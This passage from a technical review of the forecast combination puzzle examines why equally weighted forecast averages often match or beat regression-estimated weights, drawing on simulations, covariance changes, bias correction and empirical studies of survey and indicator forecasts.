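| Regression weights, T = 20 | 0.919 | 1.075 |
| Regression weights, T = 100 | 0.880 | 1.036 |
| Old best weights, known exactly | 0.871 | 1.027 |

After the swap, weights estimated from even an unlimited record of old errors give a combination that is worse than the second forecast alone, which now has a squared error of 1.

Regression weights can still beat equal weights after the errors change. With two forecasts, the old best weight does so as long as the new best weight is closer to it than to one half, which here means above 0.589. For instance, if the second forecast gets even worse, the new best weight rises and the old one still beats equal weights. With weights estimated from fifty past periods, sampling error raises the threshold to 0.63.

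### How large a change has to be

Blanc calculates how far one correlation or one standard deviation can move before equal weights do as well as regression weights. With two forecasts and an unlimited record, the correlation can fall by

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2σ₁σ₂) − ρ.

The table gives the thresholds for the example. Blanc's two-forecast formula for finite records has 1 + ρ² where the general theorem requires 1 − ρ², so the finite-record figures here use 1 − ρ².

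| Past periods | Rise in the first forecast's error standard deviation | Fall in the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 7.5% | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 9.7% | 0.52 |

After a rise of 9.7%, the first forecast is still clearly more accurate than the second, with error standard deviations of 1.10 and 1.20. Equal weights can therefore become more accurate than the previously best weights even when the same forecast remains better.

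An improvement in the better forecast can have the same effect. In one of Blanc's examples, the errors have a correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 1, so the best weights are 1.64 and −0.64. If the first standard deviation then drops to 0.01, the best weights become close to 1 and 0. The old weights now give a squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for equal weights.

In 1992, Miller, Clemen and Winkler simulated such changes with three forecasts, and Blanc reran their experiment. In one case, the error variances start at 1.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and the first falls to 1.0 after 29 periods while the correlations stay the same. By the formula above, this change raises the squared error of regression weights from 0.88 to 0.93 and lowers that of equal weights from 0.97 to 0.80. All three forecasts are now similarly accurate, but the regression still gives the first a negative weight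 on average.

This was the only clear reversal among the eight cases. In three others, the simple average already did better before the change. In two, the methods did about equally well after the change, and in the remaining two, regression weights still did better. So changes in Σ can produce the forecast combination puzzle, but a moderate change does not always do so.

More forecasts make the weights more fragile. Blanc looked for weights that would do at least as well as the simple average after a change of 0.05 in any one correlation or 10% in any one error variance. With ten forecasts and fifty past periods, unequal weights met this standard for fewer than a fifth of the covariance matrices from the M3 Competition. The true proportion is probably higher, because each matrix again comes from only 18 errors.

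It is hard to tell from estimated weights whether Σ has changed. According to Blanc, Kang (1986) found that estimated weights for forecasts of gross national product were too unstable to perform well. But in the two-forecast example, two separate records of twenty periods would typically give weights about 0.28 apart even if Σ never changed. Changes in forecast accuracy are more direct evidence that Σ has changed. *Overcoming the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Gibbs, 2015) starts from the established finding that Phillips curve forecasts, which predict inflation from measures of economic slack such as unemployment, vary significantly in accuracy over time.

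### Rolling windows and discounting

An analyst who suspects a change can estimate the weights from a rolling window of the most recent errors. A shorter window contains less outdated data but increases sampling variance. If the variances in the example swapped places twenty periods ago, the expected squared errors are approximately as follows.

| Window length | Share of outdated errors | Squared error of regression weights |
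|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.980 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.919 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.917 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.935 |
| 200 | 90% | 1.002 |

The best window reaches back slightly beyond the change, because including a few outdated errors reduces sampling variance by more than it adds in bias. But no window beats equal weights, which have a squared error of 0.910. If the change had happened fifty periods ago, a window of fifty would give 0.889. Regression weights therefore need enough periods since the last change to beat equal weights, however long the full record is.

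Discounting avoids a sharp cutoff by multiplying the importance of each past error by a factor, such as 0.9, for every period of its age. In a long record, a factor of 0.9 gives about the same sampling variance as 19 equally weighted periods, and errors more than twenty periods old still account for 12% of the total importance. A factor of 0.95 corresponds to 39 periods, but these older errors then account for 36%. In 1987, Diebold and Pauly proposed giving recent errors more weight when the relative accuracy of the forecasts drifts.

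Qian and colleagues tested windows on simulated series of 150 observations. Each value depends on the previous four values in the first fifty periods, the previous two in the next fifty, and the previous one in the last fifty. They combined six autoregressive forecasts, using between one and six past values. The table gives average squared error relative to that of the simple average. AFTER, Yang's method, shifts weight towards the forecasts that have performed best.

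| Data used for the weights | Linear regression | Inverse-variance weights | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past errors | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Last 40 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Last 20 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Shortening the window helps the two methods with little sampling error but makes the regression much less accurate. Even without breaks, fitting an intercept and six free slopes to twenty periods would raise expected squared error by more than half.

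The sizes of these effects may differ in real data. Qian and colleagues drew the coefficients uniformly between zero and one. A series with four such coefficients is stable only if they sum to less than one, which happens in one draw out of 24, so most of the simulated series would start by growing explosively.

### Aiming at the best forecast or the best combination

AFTER and linear regression have different aims, and Qian and colleagues argue that ignoring this difference accounts for part of the puzzle. AFTER is meant for what they call "combining for adaptation", when one forecast is already about as good as any combination and the task is to find it. Linear regression is meant for "combining for improvement", when a combination can clearly beat every individual forecast, as when forecasters hold different information.

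In their simulation of adaptation, one forecast uses the only relevant variable and the other is the historical mean. With long records, the simple average's squared error is 25% higher than the better forecast's if the variable contributes as much variance to the outcome as the noise does. With short records, regression does worse than the simple average when the variable contributes less than about 0.35 times the variance of the noise. AFTER does about as well as the simple average or better throughout.

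The 0.35 fits the earlier formulas for the error added by estimation. At that ratio the average's squared error is about 9% above the better forecast's, while estimating two free slopes from thirty periods adds about 7%, or 11% with an intercept. The puzzle is real for regression in this case, in that sampling error outweighs the possible gain. But a method that estimates less can still make use of past errors.

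When the two forecasts use different variables, the simple average now beats AFTER, because the average outperforms the best individual forecast, while AFTER is designed only to match it. Regression does best if the variables matter enough, but otherwise does worse than the average.

Qian and colleagues therefore propose applying AFTER a second time, to the simple average, the regression combination and the first AFTER combination. They prove that the result's average squared error exceeds that of the simple average, or of the regression combination, by at most a constant divided by T. In their simulations, it stays close to the best of the three. The guarantee is less useful when few forecasts are combined near the break-even point, because G and C are then of order 1/T and the bound, whose constant is unspecified, could exceed the difference between them. It is more useful with many forecasts,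 because the constant does not grow with K.

They also dispute the simple average's reputation for robustness. In the earlier example with two independent variables, the average has a squared error of 1.5. Adding a copy of one forecast raises the error to 1.56, and adding a forecast that always equals the outcome's mean raises it to 1.89. Published comparisons seldom include such forecasts, because researchers and professional forecasters discard poor models first.

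In a further simulation, the outcome depends on seven of twenty variables, and the candidates are the best regressions of each size. In one set of results, AFTER's squared error is 5.5% below the simple average's when screening keeps 80% of the candidates, but only 0.2% below when it keeps 10%. Regression weights go from 15% worse than the average to 2% worse. Careful screening thus removes most of the difference between methods, and a simple average succeeds partly because its members were chosen carefully.

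### Errors that current information can predict

So far, the conditional squared error has been conditional on the weights. Gibbs and Vasnev (2024), in *Conditionally optimal weights and forward-looking approaches to combining forecasts*, instead minimise the expected squared error conditional on everything known when the forecast is made.

Let b be the vector of errors that this information leads one to expect, and Σ_ξ the covariance matrix of the remaining, unpredictable errors. For given weights, the expected squared error is

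w'(Σ_ξ + bb')w = w'Σ_ξw + (w'b)²,

where the last term is the squared bias of the combination. The best weights have the usual form, with Σ_ξ + bb' in place of Σ:

(Σ_ξ + bb')⁻¹ι / (ι'(Σ_ξ + bb')⁻¹ι).

The best weights change whenever the bias b changes. If b is constant, as with a forecaster who is too low by the same amount on average, the sum-to-one regression without an intercept already allows for it, because the average products of past errors include the bias.

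The next table uses the example's covariance matrix for the unpredictable errors and tries several values of b.

| Expected error, first forecast | Expected error, second forecast | Best weight on first | Squared error with best weights | Squared error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.58 | 0.892 | 0.910 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.231 | 1.270 |
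| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | 1.839 | 3.160 |

When both forecasts have the same expected error, the weights stay at w*, because weights that sum to one cannot remove a shared bias. When both are likely to miss in the same direction by different amounts, the second weight can become negative, an effect that Radchenko and colleagues also note.

If b were known, adding it to the forecasts before combining them would reduce the squared error to 0.871 in every row. Changing the weights is a cautious alternative when b is uncertain. An error in the estimate of b passes directly into a corrected forecast, but with reweighting it only shifts the weights, and small shifts away from the best weights increase the squared error only slightly.

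Either way, the analyst must estimate b for every forecast at every date, as well as Σ_ξ. A simple method is to regress each forecast's past errors on one variable, such as the gap between actual and potential output. With twenty independent periods, estimating the intercept and slope raises expected squared error by about 11%, so this correction improves a forecast only if the variable explains at least a tenth of the error variance.

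Gibbs and Vasnev report significant gains over standard benchmarks for inflation and other macroeconomic variables, using only data available at the time. Van der Wal (2019), a bachelor's thesis also called *Conditionally Optimal Weights and Forward-Looking Approaches to Combining Forecasts*, combined forecasts from 17 models of US inflation four quarters ahead, with a rolling window of forty quarters. But none of the combinations consistently beat both equal weights and a naive forecast equal to average inflation over the past year. Letting Σ_ξ vary over time did not help.

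The thesis is not a close replication, because it used revised data and estimated the biases from the last twenty quarters of the window it had used to fit the models. Errors within that window are fitted errors, which are a poor guide to the models' errors on new data. The different result still shows that the gains depend on how well one can estimate b.

### Adding back part of the last error

Weights can't remove a bias that all the forecasts share, but an analyst can correct the combination itself. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, suggest a simple rule:

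corrected forecast = combined forecast + 0.5 × last combined error.

If the errors have a stable variance and a correlation of r from one period to the next, adding a fraction γ of the previous period's error to the forecast multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + γ² − 2γr. The best fraction is r. With a fraction of one half, the multiplier is 1.25 − r, so the correction helps if r is above 0.25.

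In Bates and Granger's airline data, the correlation is about 0.54. The better forecast has a mean squared error of 188, the simple average 150 and the corrected average 103, close to the 107 that the formula predicts. The correction reduces the error more than averaging did. However, the data cover only one year of monthly forecasts, and Liu and Vasnev already knew the correlation when they chose the fraction.

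They then corrected the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table gives the root mean squared error one quarter ahead, relative to the uncorrected average, for records up to mid-2025, excluding the pandemic years 2020–2022. Each figure uses the fixed fraction that worked best in hindsight, with zero allowed.

| Variable | Using the last error | Using an estimate of the last error | Using the last published error |
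|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column uses the error of the previous forecast, which forecasters don't yet know when they forecast the next quarter because the current quarter's figure is still unpublished. The second column replaces the missing figure with the survey's own estimate of the current quarter, and the third uses the older error that is already known. Most of the gain disappears in both columns. It also largely disappears four quarters ahead, where the best fractions reduce the error by only 1% to 3%.

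Liu and Vasnev suggest that the correlation may arise because forecasters use information slowly or incompletely, but the publication delay could also produce it. A forecast for the next quarter misses the shocks of both the current and the next quarter, so successive errors share one quarter's shocks. If the series is a random walk with shocks of equal variance, the correlation is one half even when forecasts are efficient, and nobody could exploit it in real time. That would also explain why the older error helps so little.

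One exception is consumer prices from 2022 to mid-2025, when both versions of the correction available in real time reduced the error by about an eighth, but this period has only 14 quarters. With the pandemic included, the correction that adds back half of the last error raised the root mean squared error for unemployment by 16%.

Estimating the fraction involves the same trade-off as estimating weights. In a simulation by Liu and Vasnev, the correlation between successive errors falls halfway through the record, from 0.8 to 0.2 for one forecast and from 0.6 to 0.1 for the other. After the change, the fixed fraction of one half raises squared error by 11%, and a fraction estimated from all past errors raises it by 21%. When the correlations rise instead, both corrections help, and the fixed one again does better.

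### What the correction does for estimated weights

Correlation over time also makes the estimated weights less precise. Suppose the combined forecast's error and the differences between the forecasts both have a correlation of r between adjacent periods and rᵏ between periods k apart. In long records, the variance of the least-squares weights is then (1 + r²)/(1 − r²) times as large as with independent errors. At r = 0.5 the variance is 1.67 times as large, so weights estimated from 100 periods are only as precise as weights estimated from 60 independent periods.

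Liu and Vasnev avoid this loss by estimating the weights and the fraction γ together. Their regression subtracts γ times the previous value from the outcome and from each forecast:

y_t − γy_{t−1} = w₁(f₁,t − γf₁,t−1) + w₂(f₂,t − γf₂,t−1) + … + ξ_t.

If γ is right, the remaining errors ξ_t are uncorrelated over time. They tried this on unemployment forecasts by six regular survey respondents between 2000 and 2019, filling gaps with each respondent's earlier forecasts. The table shows mean squared error from 2006 onward, relative to the uncorrected simple average.

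| Combination | No correction | Half of the last error added back |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Regression weights | 1.03 | 0.59 |

Joint estimation gives 0.53. Liu and Vasnev conclude that the correction partly resolves the puzzle, because corrected regression weights beat the uncorrected simple average. But when both have the same correction, regression weights have a squared error 14% higher than the simple average, compared with 3% higher when neither is corrected. Joint estimation narrows the gap to 3%, still in the average's favor. Like the first column of the survey results, these figures use the latest error before it was published.

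Correcting each respondent's forecasts separately before averaging them raised the squared error by 21%. This method requires separate estimates for every forecaster, while correcting the average with a fixed fraction requires none.

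## What comparisons on real forecasts have found

Researchers often combine dozens of forecasts (K) using fewer than a hundred past periods (T). Estimating the weights by regression would then add V*(K − 1)/(T − K) to expected squared error, which is often more than half of V*. Most published comparisons therefore test methods that require less estimation. Their squared error is usually a few percent higher or lower than that of equal weights, so a study's conclusion depends heavily on how precisely it can measure such a small difference.

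### Leading indicators of output

The seven-country study that gave the puzzle its name used data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors of output growth per country, each supplying one forecast. Even if all 164 quarters had been available for estimation, regression weights on 73 forecasts would have added 79% to V*.

Stock and Watson found that the most successful combinations, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to the recent performance of the individual forecasts. This puzzled them because the accuracy of those forecasts varied over time and between countries, which might be expected to favour combinations that follow recent performance. They found the result hard to explain in a stationary environment, where the behaviour of the errors doesn't change. Past accuracy is then a fair guide to future accuracy, and weights that ignore the covariances have little sampling error.

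In a 2003 article on the 2001 US recession, Stock and Watson combined forecasts of growth in GDP and industrial production made from 37 leading indicators. They compared the mean and median of the forecasts with an average whose weights were inversely proportional to each forecast's past squared error. The weights used errors going back to 1982, discounted by 5% for each quarter of age. The table gives squared errors for 1999 to 2002 relative to those of an autoregression.

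| Forecast | Mean | Median | Inverse-error weights | Mean, without money | Inverse-error weights, without money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, two quarters | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GDP, four quarters | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Production, two quarters | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Production, four quarters | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With all the indicators, inverse-error weights had a squared error 0% to 4% higher than the mean's. Regression weights estimated from the 68 quarters between 1982 and 1998 would have done far worse, with estimation error predicted to add 116% of V* to their squared error.

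Smith and Wallis re-examined this study and concluded that it supports their explanation, sampling error in the weights. But sampling error alone seems too small to produce a 4% difference. At this rate of discounting, the past errors provide as much information as a little under forty equally weighted quarters. For 37 equally accurate forecasts whose errors are normal and have correlations of 0.5, sampling error in the inverse-error weights would add only about 0.1% to squared error. Overlap between successive four-quarter forecasts might triple that, to about 0.3%.

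A more plausible cause is that the indicators' accuracy changed. Building permits and consumer confidence fell sharply around the 1990 recession but held up well into the 2001 one, so weights based on past errors could favor indicators that had worked in the earlier recession but did not in the later one. Chance is another possibility, because the test covers only 13 two-quarter forecasts and 11 four-quarter forecasts, all from a single episode.

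The differences also matter little in practice. A 4% higher squared error means a typical error about 2% larger, so a forecaster who usually misses growth by 2 percentage points would miss it by 2.04.

Choosing which forecasts to include mattered about as much as weighting them. Dropping the indicators based on the money supply, which had been unreliable in many countries for years, reduced the squared error of the mean forecast by 1% to 4%. Some single indicators did much better than any combination. For instance, forecasts of GDP four quarters ahead based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had a squared error a third below the autoregression's. But Stock and Watson doubt that a forecaster in 1999 could have known which indicators would succeed.

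### The European Central Bank's survey

The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters about euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment every quarter since 1999. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used this survey to compare the simple average with many other rules, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights, Bayesian shrinkage and principal components, which summarise the forecasts by a few common movements. For growth and unemployment, only a few rules did better than the simple average on new data. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

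When researchers try many rules on the same record, some are likely to win by luck. With twenty independent rules that have no real advantage, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level. The chance is lower for rules that use the same forecasts, because their results tend to be correlated. To account for having tried many rules, Genre and colleagues used White's reality check, which compares the best rule's advantage with the largest advantage likely to arise by luck among all the rules tried.

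In their working paper, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) reported that the improvement for inflation still appeared significant after they allowed for the search. In the published article, they were more cautious and warned against assuming that any of the improvements would persist.

In *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) combined the forecasts of 63 of the survey's forecasters using a rolling five-year window. Because the window contains only twenty quarters, infinitely many sets of weights that sum to one would fit the past perfectly. They therefore also required the weights to be non-negative, which makes the problem manageable without having to tune a penalty.

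One study compared forecasts combined using estimated weights with the equally weighted average that the European Central Bank publishes. For growth one year ahead, the mean squared error was 2.80 with estimated weights and 2.76 with equal weights, a difference of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03. For inflation, estimated weights reduced the error from 0.84 to 0.77, and the standard error of the difference was 0.01.

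The constraints gave most forecasters a weight of exactly zero rather than pulling the weights towards equality. They kept between one and six forecasters for growth and between two and five for inflation. Discarding so many forecasters can add little error if their errors are highly correlated. For example, if all the errors have equal variances and correlations of 0.95, the average of three forecasts has a squared error only 1.7% higher than the average of 63. The measured loss for growth was 1.4%.

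Estimated weights may have had more room to improve inflation forecasts because forecasters can predict too low or too high for years, and the weights can favour those who have been least biased. This would help for as long as the bias lasted.

Conflitti and colleagues also combined the probability distributions that respondents report, choosing weights to maximise the average log score. The estimated weights scored higher than equal weights by 0.24 for inflation (standard error 0.10) and by an insignificant 0.01 for growth. The difference for inflation means that the forecast combined with estimated weights gave the actual inflation rate a probability about 27% higher, on geometric average. This agrees with the result for point forecasts, but both results come from the same forecasters and largely the same years.

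A more elaborate method did better at forecasting growth. *Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020) uses a Bayesian prior under which most weights are close to zero and the rest are close to each other. The paper covers 23 forecasters and 70 surveys, and tests a two-step lasso as well. For a sum-to-one regression on 23 forecasts, estimating the weights would add a predicted 47% of V* to the expected squared error, even if all 70 quarters were used for estimation.

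| Variable | Forecasters | Estimated weights | Squared error relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 63 | Non-negative, summing to one | 1.01 |
| Inflation | 63 | Non-negative, summing to one | 0.92 |
| Growth | 23 | Prior favouring a few similar weights | 0.93 |
| Growth | 23 | Two-step lasso | 1.05 |

Diebold and Shin's two-step lasso had a lower error than the simple average on the same survey, but they chose its penalties in hindsight. In *Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting*, the lasso's root mean squared error was 1.54, compared with 1.50 for the average. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the change from clearly better to slightly worse suggests that much of the lasso's advantage in the first study came from choosing the penalties in hindsight.

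### A recent comparison with six forecasters

Liu and Vasnev's 2026 comparison of US unemployment forecasts is closer to a direct test of the formula for C because it combines only six respondents' forecasts. Without any correction for past errors, regression weights gave a squared error 3% higher than the simple average did.

Six years of quarterly data, from 2000 to 2005, were available before the test began. With six forecasts and 24 quarters, estimating the weights is predicted to add 28% of V* to the combined forecast's error variance. If the estimation sample then grew every quarter until 2019, the predicted increase would fall to about 7% of V* and average about 13% over the test.

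If those assumptions hold, regression weights did only 3% worse than equal weights because the gain G was also large, roughly 9% of V*. Successive errors were strongly correlated, which makes estimated weights less precise, so the gain may have been even larger. The best weights can therefore be substantially better than equal weights even when the simple average narrowly beats estimated weights. The near-tie between the two methods in Elliott and Liao's groups of three forecasters can be interpreted similarly.

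### Learning weights from more data

Someone forecasting many series can estimate a single set of weights from all of them together. With ten forecasts of each series and twenty past periods, regression weights estimated separately for each series would add 90% to V*. If 1,000 series shared the same best weights and had independent errors, weights estimated from all 20,000 observations would add less than 0.05%. In practice the best weights differ between series, so pooling replaces sampling error with the average loss from using the same weights for every series.

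The M4 Competition, a 2018 forecasting contest, had enough series to estimate combination weights from many series together. The entry by Montero-Manso and colleagues combined several standard forecasting models, using decision trees fitted to thousands of series to set the weights from features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. The weights could therefore differ between series without a separate estimate for each. According to *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022), the top three methods all shared information across series, and this entry was one of them.

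Simple combinations were not far behind. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series and that the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts. These rankings do not isolate the effect of the weights, because the entries combined different models, and an equally weighted combination can beat one with better weights if its models are better.

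More observations do not always make estimated weights perform better. In *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model*, Clements and Vasnev treat a standard model of stock-market volatility as a combination of three forecasts: the previous day's volatility and the averages for the previous week and month. Analysts normally estimate the weights by least squares. For the Dow Jones index, Clements and Vasnev found that a simple average of the three forecasts was much more accurate than the estimated weights at every horizon and in different periods.

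The kind of sampling error described by the formula for C is too small to explain a dramatic difference here. With normal, independent errors, estimating an intercept and three free slopes from 1,000 days would add only about 0.4% to squared error. But volatility occasionally spikes enormously, and a few crisis days can dominate a least-squares fit. The relationship between past and future volatility may also differ between crises and calmer periods. Either problem could leave the estimated weights far from the best ones, even with a long record.

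Epidemic forecasting has the same problem and less data. In 2023, Ray and co-authors compared trained and untrained combinations of probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. Individual forecasts were sometimes out of line with the reported data, and the forecasting teams' relative accuracy changed over time. Ray and co-authors considered an equally weighted median a good choice under these conditions, but found that trained combinations could help when some teams had consistently performed well.

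Estimated weights look more promising for a company's forecasts of its own cash flows. In a case study, Blanc combines forecasts made by the company's staff with one or two statistical forecasts. Staff know about events that are not in a statistical model's data, but they are more prone to finding patterns in noise, so the errors of the two kinds of forecast should be less alike than those of two economists reading the same news. There are also few weights to estimate. With 24 past periods, the predicted loss from estimating them is 4.5% of V* for two forecasts and 9.5% for three. But Blanc notes that when a new person takes over the judgmental forecast, its biases are likely to change, and weights fitted to the predecessor's errors may no longer suit it.

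### Incomplete panels

Forecasters join and leave surveys over time. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, point out that this makes conventional least-squares weights infeasible, because the regression needs a forecast from every respondent in every period. Researchers must therefore drop forecasters, fill the gaps or use a rule that works without a complete panel, such as a simple average of the forecasts available in each period.

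Conflitti and colleagues dropped forecasters who had missed more than 25 of the 48 surveys, so someone could miss just over half and stay in the panel. They filled each gap with the forecaster's most recent answer, which may be out of date by the time it enters the regression. They tried two other methods and concluded that their results did not change significantly.

The benchmark, however, was the average forecast of everyone who responded to each survey, while the estimated combination used 63 selected forecasters, with their missing answers filled in. Part of the 8% improvement for inflation could therefore come from the choice of panel rather than the estimated weights. An equally weighted average of the same 63 completed records would have separated the two effects.

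*No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) replaces each missing forecast with the average of those reported that quarter. This makes a frequently absent forecaster's record resemble the group average, which raises the correlations between forecasters' errors and brings equal weights closer to the best weights. In its evaluation sample of 35 quarters, the error variances were similar and the correlations centred on 0.995. If all the errors had equal variances and exactly that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of forecasts would reduce squared error by only 0.5% compared with using one.

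*No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* finds the success of equal weights unsurprising under these conditions, partly because the regression weights are numerically unstable. The regression's condition number, which measures how strongly small changes in the data can affect the coefficients, was 31,112. Unstable weights are hard to interpret, but similarity between the forecasts does not by itself increase the forecast error that comes from estimating the weights. A short record with many forecasters is therefore the stronger reason to expect regression to fail.

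*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) tests using a language model to combine the European survey's forecasts, citing the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from so few surveys.

### Small differences and unusual quarters

A few exceptional quarters can determine the result of a comparison. Conflitti and colleagues tested forecasts over roughly 25 quarters, including the 2008–2009 recession. A growth forecast that missed by 6 percentage points in one of those quarters would add 1.4 to the mean squared error, half of the reported total.

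A small difference between the combinations' forecasts in such a quarter is enough to change their ranking. If one combination missed by 6.0 points and the other by 6.1, their squared errors would differ by 1.21. Averaged over 25 quarters, that is about 0.05, slightly more than the measured difference of 0.04 for growth. The result for growth is therefore very weak evidence about which weights would do better in the next 25 quarters.

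Extreme observations also affect the results in *Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting*, where removing three outliers reduces the simple average's root mean squared error from 1.50 to 1.33. The three methods rank the same with or without the outliers, which makes the result somewhat more convincing, but both comparisons use the same forecasters and the same economic history.

Researchers cannot always attach a standard error to the difference. Stock and Watson gave none for the 2001 recession because their autoregression was a special case of the competing model in some quarters but not in others, and no suitable method existed yet. Conflitti and colleagues reported standard errors adjusted for correlation over time, but forecasts one year ahead overlap from quarter to quarter, so their test contains only about six separate years. Adjusted standard errors tend to be too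 small in such short records, so the evidence from inflation forecasts is probably weaker than a difference of seven standard errors suggests. Tests also have low power, so an insignificant difference is weak evidence that two sets of weights are equally good.

Even the statistically significant improvement for inflation is small in practice, reducing the root mean squared error from about 0.92 to 0.88 percentage points. For growth, the simple average's advantage is about 0.01 points. Both differences are smaller than the tenth of a point to which statistical offices usually round inflation and growth.
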